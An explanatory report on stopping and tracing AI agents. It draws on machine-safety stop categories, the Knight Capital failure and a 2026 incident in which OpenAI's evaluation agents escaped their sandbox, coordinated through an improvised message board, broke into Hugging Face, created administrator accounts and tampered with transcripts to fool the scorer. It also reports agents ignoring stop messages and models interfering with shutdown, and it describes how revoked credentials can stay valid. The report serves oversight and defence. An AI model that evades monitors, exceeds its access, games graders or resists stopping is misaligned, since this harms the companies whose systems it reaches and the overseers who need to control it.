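# Kill switches and execution lineage for autonomous AI agents

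## What are a kill switch and an execution lineage?

A kill switch for an AI agent is any mechanism that lets a person or a monitoring program halt the agent. An execution lineage is a record that links each of the agent's actions and outputs to the inputs behind it. Kill switches have long been used in industrial machinery, and lineage records in data processing. Agents need both because they act on systems that other people own and depend on. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI rebuilt its procedures for stopping agents in 2026 after some of its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

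### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and returns text. The model alone cannot send an email or pay a bill, so it needs ordinary software around it, called the harness. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) describes the harness as a control layer that assembles prompts, manages tools and memory, and determines whether the work continues, branches or ends.

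The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness builds a prompt from the task, the list of available tools and whatever has happened so far, and the model returns text. If that text is a tool call (a request, in an agreed format, for an action such as changing a supplier's bank details), the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. Everything from the first input to the last effect is one run. Rosen and Rosen write the loop as s(t+1) = f(s(t), LLM, tools), meaning that the next state depends on the current state, the model and the tools. They describe that state as implicit. It sits in the accumulated conversation, and the loop doesn't record which part of the conversation a given step relied on.

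An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. Each subagent runs its own loop, often as a separate process and sometimes on another machine. Many agents have a memory, a file or database that remains after the run ends. The harness copies notes from it into later prompts. To act on anything outside itself, such as a bank account or a database, the harness needs credentials, the passwords and keys that show that a request has permission. Credentials stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them, even if the agent has stopped running.

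Unlike closing a word processor, which ends everything the program was doing, closing an agent ends its loop and possibly little else. Its tool calls have already handed work to other systems, which keep running. The hardware has no single off switch either. Axios points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many machines at once.

### The invoice example

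Suppose a company asks an agent to process 40 emails that appear to come from 40 different suppliers. The agent starts three subagents: one extracts the invoice details, one updates the supplier records, and one prepares payments. Email 17 looks like the rest, but it was written by a fraudster, who asks the company to pay that supplier through a new bank account that the fraudster controls. The other 39 emails are genuine.

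Some time later an employee notices. By then the agent and its subagents have

- changed one supplier record, which now holds the false account,
- sent one payment to that account,
- placed two more payments to it in the payment system's queue, and
- stored a note in the agent's memory giving the "new" account for future use.

The employee has two questions. What must she halt now? And what came from email 17?

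She could start by ending the main agent's process, but that would stop too little. The subagents may keep running, since they are separate processes. Even if they stop, the two queued payments will still go out on schedule, because the queue belongs to the payment system. Next month a new run will read the note in memory and may pay the false account again, even if somebody has corrected the supplier record by then.

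Or she could halt everything. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Halting the whole account would stop all three subagents, but it would also hold up 39 honest suppliers and every other agent the company runs, and it would not undo the false record, the note or the sent payment. Having four options is useful, but the employee can't choose sensibly between them until she knows how far the contents of email 17 have spread. If the only effective stop is very disruptive, she also has a reason to check before using it, and the agents will keep working through the queue while she does.

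A complete record is also not enough if the company can't stop the agent. The employee could trace all five effects (the record, the note and three payments) to email 17, but the second and third payments would still go out. The complete record would help with the claim against the bank.

### Stop categories from machine safety

Machine builders decided long ago that the word "stop" is too vague for a specification. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for the company's robot arms. The middle column below gives their meaning for a machine. The right-hand column is an analogy, since the standard covers motors, not software.

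| Category | In a machine | In an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End every process and revoke the credentials immediately, whatever is in progress |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Accept no new steps from the model, finish or undo the current tool call, cancel queued work, end the subagents, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Hold the loop between two steps, with the prompt, memory and credentials intact |

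Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control equipment, describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains that a rotating motor then coasts down unless something stops it mechanically. An agent's actions can also continue after the stop, as with the two queued payments. Unlike a motor, an agent may also leave incomplete records. If the harness sent a payment order but stopped before recording the bank's reply, its files don't show whether the money left.

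In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power while it brakes and loses it only at standstill. An agent similarly needs its credentials to shut down in an orderly way. Cancelling the two queued payments takes a valid login to the payment system, so if the operator revokes that login first, the shutdown can no longer cancel them. A category 1 stop takes longer than category 0, and it assumes that the software running the shutdown is trustworthy. The stop is out-of-band if the harness runs the shutdown sequence whatever the model returns. If the operator types a message asking the agent to wind up its work, the stop is in-band and works only if the model obeys. When the operator suspects the harness itself, category 0 is probably the better choice, even though it leaves work unfinished.

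Category 2 suits an employee who wants ten minutes to check a suspicion. Lenze notes that a motor stopped this way keeps its power supply and all its control functions, while the drive monitors its position at standstill. A paused agent also needs monitoring, because its credentials still work and the text of email 17 is still in the conversation when the loop resumes. The first edition of the international standard on emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), required category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment, and both end with the power off. By that reasoning, a pause is a useful control but should not count as the emergency stop.

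The third edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) contains several rules that carry over to agents with little change. A single human action must trigger the emergency stop. The stop overrides all other functions and holds until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. Much server software automatically restarts any process that stops, so an agent's harness can break this rule without anyone intending it. Each button has a "span of control", the section of machinery it is designed to stop. For an agent, the designer has to decide whether that span includes the subagents. The standard also treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, never a replacement for them. In the invoice example, the missing safeguard is a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes a bank account.

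Another ISO rule, which is much harder to satisfy, requires the designer to ensure that whoever presses the button need not think about the consequences and that stopping creates no additional hazards. The designer of a factory machine can work out beforehand what it will do when it stops, but the consequences of stopping an agent depend on what it has done so far in the run, which changes from minute to minute. A halted system is in a safe state when it and everything it touched can be left alone without further harm. A stopped lathe is usually in a safe state, but an agent stopped with two fraudulent payments in a queue is not, and bringing it into one requires an up-to-date list of what it has touched.

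Some equipment has to stay on for an emergency stop to be safe. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which clamps a workpiece in place and may have to keep operating after the stop. For an agent, good candidates to leave on are the service that writes the record and any hold someone has placed on the payment queue.

### Pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing

The machine standard does not cover reversal of motion, although it allows an emergency stop to include it. With agents, much of the work is reversing what they have done. Safety guidance for agents therefore uses a wider term, interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect or stop an agent, or reverse what it has done, at any moment, and that the agent cannot interfere with the controls.

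Pausing holds the run between steps so that it can continue later. Redirecting changes the agent's course mid-run, for instance by telling it to skip supplier 17 and continue with the other 39. This preserves the legitimate work, but it relies on the model to follow the new instruction unless the harness also blocks payments to supplier 17. Stopping ends the run. None of the three undoes what the agent has already done.

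Reversal means undoing what the agent did, and how well it works depends on the effect. Someone can restore the old bank details in the supplier record, delete the note and cancel the two queued payments. For the payment that has already left, the company can only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as asking the bank to recall the money, and the attempt may fail. Whoever controls the database and the bank account has to carry out the reversal, and they may be in a different department or company from whoever controls the agent.

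The condition that the agent cannot interfere is the least settled part. In the invoice example, someone has deceived the agent, but nothing suggests that it would resist being stopped. A system that does resist is a harder problem, and Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop one designed to evade them. The vendor MuleSoft claims that its kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

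### Logs, traces and lineage records

People often use "log", "trace" and "lineage" interchangeably, but the differences matter for the employee's second question. A log is a list of events and their times, recorded by a piece of software. For example, the payment system's log has an entry for a payment to a certain account at 10:42. A trace is the time-ordered record of the steps in one run. In this run, the reading subagent opened emails 16, 17 and 18 in that order, another subagent changed a supplier record, and a third sent a payment. A lineage record adds the connections between these steps. The account number in the payment came from the supplier record, where it had been copied from email 17.

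The order of events does not establish those connections. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, gives a similar example. A flat log can show that an agent retrieved a webpage and later called its email tool, without showing whether the recipient's address came from the webpage, the user or the model's own reasoning. The survey represents a run as a graph, in which the points are pieces of content and steps, and the links are relations such as "used" and "derived from". It excludes links that mean only "came after". *GRADE* (2026) also represents an agent's run as a graph and follows the same rule, so two steps that ran one after the other but exchanged nothing have no dependency link between them. In the invoice example, the reading subagent opened email 18 straight after email 17, but no content passed from one to the other,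 so this rule clears email 18.

Links also differ in how trustworthy they are. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the harness emits as it runs, links that a person or a model infers afterwards, and links that the agent reports about itself, which they consider the weakest. The harness can record that the text of email 17 was in the prompt when a subagent changed the supplier record. But a log alone cannot establish the stronger claim that the subagent would not have changed the record without email 17.

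"Execution lineage" has two senses. Broadly, it is any record that links outputs to the inputs they came from, however it was obtained, and a plainer name is "lineage record". Rosen and Rosen use the term more narrowly, for a way of running the work in which every step declares its inputs before it starts and may read nothing else, so running the work also produces the record of what depended on what. A plainer name for that design is "dependency-graph execution". An agent that runs as an ordinary loop can have a lineage only in the broad sense, and someone has to build it by adding recording to the harness or reconstructing the links from the trace afterwards.

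## What happened when runaway software had to be stopped and traced?

Four times matter when software gets out of control: when the harm began, when someone noticed, when someone found the cause, and when the last part stopped. The time to stop is the interval between the system's first and last harmful actions. Public records show these times fairly precisely for a stock-trading program that misfired for 45 minutes in 2012 and for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The trading program contained no AI, so it is the simpler case to start with.

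### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router was a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The router should have stopped sending smaller orders once they had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted.

The fullest account of what went wrong is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement with the SEC, the US market regulator, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The router still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed shares to another part of the router and never retested Power Peg. In 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that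 had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July it installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked his work. The flag now started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. An internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and had sent 97 of these emails by the opening. The emails named the router and the faulty code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

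When the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders triggered the old code. The router kept sending smaller orders for each one, however many shares it had already traded. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 per customer order. The SEC said in its press release that this happened in the first 45 minutes after the opening, so the router averaged roughly 1,500 trades a second and stopped at about 10:15.

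Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The staff's monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where this one came from. A lineage record linking each trade to the server that had ordered it would have pointed to the eighth server.

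Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse, although undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response when a system fails just after an update. The new code had kept those seven servers from running Power Peg, and without it, incoming orders started the old code there too. The SEC does not say when the team removed the new code or when anyone identified the true cause.

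Knight could have disconnected the router from the market without diagnosing the fault. It had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, although one of the firm's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. On average, each minute of delay added about 89,000 trades and $10 million in eventual losses, so even a crude stop would have saved a lot of money if used early.

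Knight was still at risk after it stopped the router. It held a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had never meant to buy. It also had a net short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors had also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

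Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk left test data in use after a weekend exercise and generated live price quotes from it. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but according to the SEC, it never considered whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

### Early signs at OpenAI

Knight's router repeated one mistake, and Knight's staff could see from the size of the account that something was wrong, whereas OpenAI's agents did thousands of different things, many of which looked like their assigned work. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a routine evaluation called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and measures whether the agent can exploit it. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched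 off to measure the models' full ability. The more active of the two models tested was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, as 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same internal service to get software packages, and from 12 May they left notes for each other there. These notes grew into an improvised message board.

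OpenAI's staff saw parts of this early. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

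Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control over it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running less than six hours after opening the incident. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), citing OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company also deleted the agents' messages. This is consistent with preserving the storage if OpenAI kept a copy and deleted the messages only from the live service.

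The compromised server was repaired quickly. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time that it existed or see the significance of agents communicating. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, about 63 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had set up a new message board.

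OpenAI had trained the persistent model while the old board was in use, so clearing the messages could not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI's later review found that, in rare cases, agents had learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had then reinforced the habit. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them. Unlike Knight's staff, who had removed the wrong code, OpenAI's staff closed a real security hole, but they missed the reason agents had gone looking for one.

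### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents left their test environment again on 8 July and reached the internet. The next day they ran code on a system that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, so the harm to outsiders arguably began then. The harm to Hugging Face began at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from the company's production systems.

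Twenty-six minutes later, credentials for Hugging Face were on the message board. After that, stopping the agent that had obtained them would have achieved little, because any agent that read the board could use them. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, which would still have been slightly too slow here. Some harm happens even faster. An agent with the right permissions can delete a database in one tool call, so a control is only useful there if it acts before the call goes through.

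Hugging Face later reconstructed what the agents had done. Its summary, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

The total overstates the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that every destructive call the agents made to a cloud service used a setting that only simulates the result. But enough actions worked that, by OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code on a single machine to holding administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

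OpenAI did nothing to end the attack on Hugging Face, because it did not yet know about it. OpenAI later let METR, an AI evaluation organisation, examine its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why they ended. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly, METR thinks, because the agents had found little that helped them. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, so the attack there took about 58 hours to stop.

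Hugging Face stopped and traced an attack by an autonomous agent system without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. The company detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort through security signals and then correlating them. Because the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, it also changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

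### Agents that took instructions from other runs

A record kept separately for each run would have missed much of the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and run. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had assigned to them, after reading messages written by agents in other runs.

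One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Even the lower figure would mean that many runs had an important input that was not in the task OpenAI had set.

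In the invoice example, the harness at least has a record of which subagents the main agent started, but here no agent had started the others. Anyone tracing the attack from a single run would have found a message on the board, then had to work out which run had posted it, and so on back through the chain.

The same pattern makes agents harder to stop. If OpenAI had ended the coordinator's run on 10 July, its assignments would have stayed on the board and in the prompts of the agents that had read them. Some effects depended on a run ending. METR describes agents setting up automatic "trip-wires" that sent information about the scoring system to the board after the agent that made them had stopped running.

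METR could not tell how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction. It judges that the group reached some milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, because some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But it also saw the agents break down into conflicts. By 13 July, the agents had still not achieved their goal of finding a general way to fool the scoring system.

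### From the alert to the last shutdown

OpenAI received the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, nearly six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The alert was about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, not the attack. Times in the table are counted from when an agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. The time of the last recorded action comes from Hugging Face's summary, as Schneier quotes it, and the other times come from OpenAI.

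| Date (UTC) | Event | Time since the harm began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent obtains internal data from Hugging Face | – |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct | 2 days 10 hours |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert at OpenAI | 8 days 7 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 9 days |
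| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report all workloads of the model family shut down | 12 days |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | 14 days |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | 18 days |

Responders began to stop the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. They also created an administrator account for themselves and took over part of the evaluation's own infrastructure. At 17:34, three minutes before the first stops, an agent solved the evaluation's task. The administrator account lasted until 00:55 the next morning.

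Some of these agents ran in a separate evaluation run, on a different model from the two that had attacked Hugging Face. They regained administrator rights with keys that earlier agents had left in the package service, even though the earlier runs had ended days before. The note left in memory in the invoice example carries the same risk.

Responders therefore had to do more than end the runs. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also had to rebuild a whole cluster of servers.

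Later that day OpenAI learned, largely by chance, what its agents had done at Hugging Face. Responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an outside storage account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service in its investigation. These three matches connected the cases. The companies had already been in touch on 17 July, when OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data, but neither knew then that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

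After the link, OpenAI still took nine days to find everything it wanted to stop. A model under development exists in many saved versions, called checkpoints, and staff can run any of them separately. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload of the research model's family was shut down. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and the models derived from it. It doesn't explain what had still been running in between. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, which it had missed presumably because hardly anyone used it. OpenAI does not report any harm from this checkpoint. The delay suggests an incomplete inventory more than continuing danger, but responders can't know when they have finished without a full list of what is running.

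OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but the company made this estimate itself, with hindsight. The estimate also covers only when staff would have been alerted, not whether they would have stopped the run. The people who received the 27 June alert let the run continue.

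### Reconstructing the attack afterwards

Hugging Face could produce its detailed timeline because it matched its own logs against some of the agents' logs, according to the summary that Schneier quotes. While fighting off the intrusion, it had recovered the agents' logs from an outside system that they had been using as a base.

Reading so many records was difficult. Hugging Face gave the work to language models and reports that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs to review and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. It gave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and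 used roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free.

Even with these records, the investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked. Many of them were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so searching for solutions would have made little sense. METR's explanation is probably better, because METR had read the agents' reasoning and messages, whereas Hugging Face had mostly a list of actions. It also fits OpenAI's finding that 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

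METR and OpenAI disagree about whether the records themselves are accurate. To hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it had, and expects the real number to be somewhat higher because more sophisticated tampering would have been harder to detect. All the instances it noticed were small tests, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR, or if the two teams were counting different attempts.

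## Where can a stop be placed, and what does each place miss?

Ending the agents' runs was not enough for OpenAI's responders in July 2026, because the agents still had other ways to act. An agent's action depends on the model, the harness and often a gateway, a server that relays tool calls and can refuse them. It also depends on a network, hardware and a credential that the receiving service accepts. A stop can act at any of these points, but anything that has already passed that point continues.

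The times in the table are typical for an operator who has the control ready. They leave out the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do.

| Where the stop acts | What it cuts | How quickly | What can keep running | What else it halts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message to the model | Nothing, unless the model obeys | At the next model call, if at all | Everything | Nothing |
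| Harness loop | Further model calls and tool calls | After the current tool call | Programs the agent has already started | Nothing outside that agent |
| Gateway | Tool calls that pass through it | At the next tool call | The loop, and calls that take another route | Other agents, if the rule is broad |
| Credentials | Access to services that accept them | From seconds to over an hour | Local work, and access through other credentials | Everything that shares the credential |
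| Network | Connections to other machines | Seconds | Local work, such as deleting files | Everything on the same connection |
| Process or virtual machine | The agent's own software | Seconds | Programs elsewhere, and copies that restart automatically | Everything in the same process or virtual machine |
| Model's serving endpoint | The model's replies | At the next model call | Programs already started, and agents that can switch models | Every agent that uses the endpoint |
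| Hardware | Power or computation | Seconds, once someone can reach the switch | Other machines | Everything on that machine |

### Telling the agent to stop

Typing "stop" is the only in-band stop in the table, and it can fail in two ways. The message may arrive late, because the model receives only what the harness puts in its next prompt, and a harness in the middle of a long tool call may hold the message until the call ends. The model may also receive the message on time and continue anyway.

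Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had this problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through a chat app. She says she asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It had behaved well on a small test inbox. On the real one it started deleting email and kept going after she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer to end it. The evidence is her account on X and the screenshots she posted.

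Yue thought the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. She thought the summary had left out her instruction to wait. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of the same risk and suggests repeating critical instructions. But compaction would explain only why the agent started deleting, not why it continued after she told it to stop. Her stop messages were new, so they should have been in the latest part of the conversation if the harness had delivered them. Her account doesn't settle whether the harness held them back or the model received them and didn't follow them.

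Lee, Kim and Park, in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured how often a model obeys a stop after the stop reaches it. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, assumes a website owner wants to halt someone else's malicious agent but can change only the site's content. Each agent received one of 550 harmful requests, such as gathering personal details from a site, reworded in ways that often get around a model's refusals. The researchers put the stop text in the second web page of each run, so every agent that had not already refused would read it. They counted a run as halted only if the agent stopped when it first read the text, before taking any harmful action.

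They compared four texts: a direct command to stop, a notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters that software had optimised to trigger refusals in a different model, and a passage called AutoGuard. Software selected AutoGuard from 100 candidate passages because it worked best across several models. Unlike the direct command, it is meant to lead a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. The halt rates below are averages over 13 combinations of model and agent set-up, and exclude runs in which the model refused before reaching the text. The right-hand column comes from 250 harmless tasks run on one model, GPT-5.2.

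| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted at once | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

On average, even the best text halted fewer than half of the malicious runs. Results varied widely between models. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of runs on Grok-4.3 when the agent could also see the pages as images. Averaged over all four texts, the halt rate was 46 percent on GPT-5.2 and 9 percent on Gemma 4. Anyone running a malicious agent could also take a minute to add a standing instruction to ignore stop messages. With that instruction, the halt rate fell sharply, to 16 percent for AutoGuard and 8 percent for the direct command.

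The texts that worked also stopped nearly all harmless tasks. When the page contained the direct command, GPT-5.2 went from completing most of its harmless tasks to almost none. Lee and colleagues call this a denial of service and suggest putting the texts only on sensitive pages, such as payment and account settings pages.

These figures probably overstate what a website owner would achieve, since some agents would never open the right page. They also come from a single run of each test, cover only agents that browse the web, and record whether the agent halted, not whether it did any damage. The figures could be too low for an agent's own operator, because a model may give more weight to a message from its user than to text it finds on a website. KILLBENCH doesn't test that.

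Stopping agents through the text they read has a deeper problem, because the fraudster in the invoice example also reached the agent through text, in an email. Developers try to make models ignore instructions in emails and web pages, and the better they succeed, the less likely a stop message on a web page is to work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a kill switch of this kind would have to work despite those defences.

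An agent may not obey an order to stop, even when the order is legitimate and clear. In experiments by Palisade Research, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. A message is still useful for redirecting an agent that is working normally, because it is easy to send and disturbs nobody else, but it shouldn't count as the emergency stop. The NCSC also advises organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

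### Stopping the loop or blocking its tool calls

The simplest out-of-band stop is a setting that the harness checks before each model call and each tool call. The check before each tool call is necessary because a single model reply can contain several tool calls, and a harness that checks only once per reply will carry out all of them before it stops.

A stop in the harness affects one agent and can preserve everything the agent was working on. It can't cancel a tool call that has already been sent. If the agent's last call started a program that deletes old files one by one, the program may keep deleting them after the loop has ended. The stop also depends on the harness being intact. An agent that can edit files on the computer where its harness runs may be able to change the harness too, so the stop setting and the code that checks it should be stored where the agent can't write.

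A gateway gives the operator a control outside the harness. Because it can inspect the content of each call, it can block calls selectively. In the invoice example, it could refuse every payment to the false account and let payments to the other 39 suppliers through. A security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends monitoring the gateway for sudden spikes in the number of calls, unusually large downloads and repeated refusals of permission. But a gateway can stop only what passes through it, so it misses commands that the agent runs on its own computer and direct connections to services for which the agent holds a password. To prevent those direct connections, the network has to block every route out of the agent's machine except the one to the gateway.

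MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, whose four scopes range from one request to a whole company account, works at this kind of relay point. MuleSoft says that a hard stop blocks the agent's traffic to the model and to other agents at all of its relay servers at once, so the agent can't avoid the stop by switching servers. It also says that one "Restore" command returns the agent to exactly the state it was in before, and that nobody has to repair data manually. This would be useful if it works, since operators will stop an agent sooner if a false alarm is easy to undo. But if a supplier's record changed while the agent was frozen, the restored agent will continue with out-of-date information.

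The security company CrowdStrike launched an AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike lists three controls: terminate the running agent, keep it from starting again on chosen computers, and cut off its access to the company network. The announcement says that a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs", but later says that termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", which is the laptop or server running the agent. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also describes endpoint termination as planned. So at launch, the first control could block an agent's traffic but could not end its process.

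This matters because two months earlier CrowdStrike (2026) had called the endpoint the control point for AI agent security. An agent blocked at the gateway may still be able to change files on the laptop where it runs. The announcement doesn't describe the other two controls as unfinished, and cutting the agent's network access would limit what it could do elsewhere. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, a competing security company, raised another problem in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop.

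### Why a revoked credential can still work

Most online services recognise an agent by an access token, a short piece of text that works rather like a day pass. Revoking it sounds immediate but often isn't, because of the way many services check tokens:

1. The harness logs in to an identity service and receives an access token. It usually also gets a refresh token, which it can later exchange for a new access token.
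2. The access token states whom it belongs to, what it permits and when it expires. The identity service adds a digital signature, so nobody can alter these details unnoticed.
3. The harness sends the access token with every tool call. The payment system, for example, checks the signature, the permissions and the expiry time. It already holds the key it needs to check the signature, so it doesn't contact the identity service.
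4. The operator revokes the agent's access. The identity service cancels the refresh token and will issue no more access tokens, but it sends nothing to the payment system.
5. The existing access token passes the payment system's checks until it expires. Only then does the harness need a new one, which the identity service refuses to issue.

The gap between steps 4 and 5 can be long. According to Microsoft's documentation, access tokens from Entra ID, its identity service, last between 60 and 90 minutes by default. Temporary credentials for a role in Amazon's cloud last an hour by default, and administrators can set this to between 15 minutes and 12 hours. At the pace of the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, a token with an hour left would allow about 320 more actions, and one with five minutes left would allow about 27.

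The payment system can close the gap by checking the token with the identity service on every call. Revocation then takes effect at the next call, but every call is slightly slower and fails if the identity service is down. Alternatively, the identity service can send a notice when someone revokes access. Microsoft offers this for some services as continuous access evaluation. According to its documentation, a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours because it can cancel them early, so a lost notice would leave a much longer gap than before.

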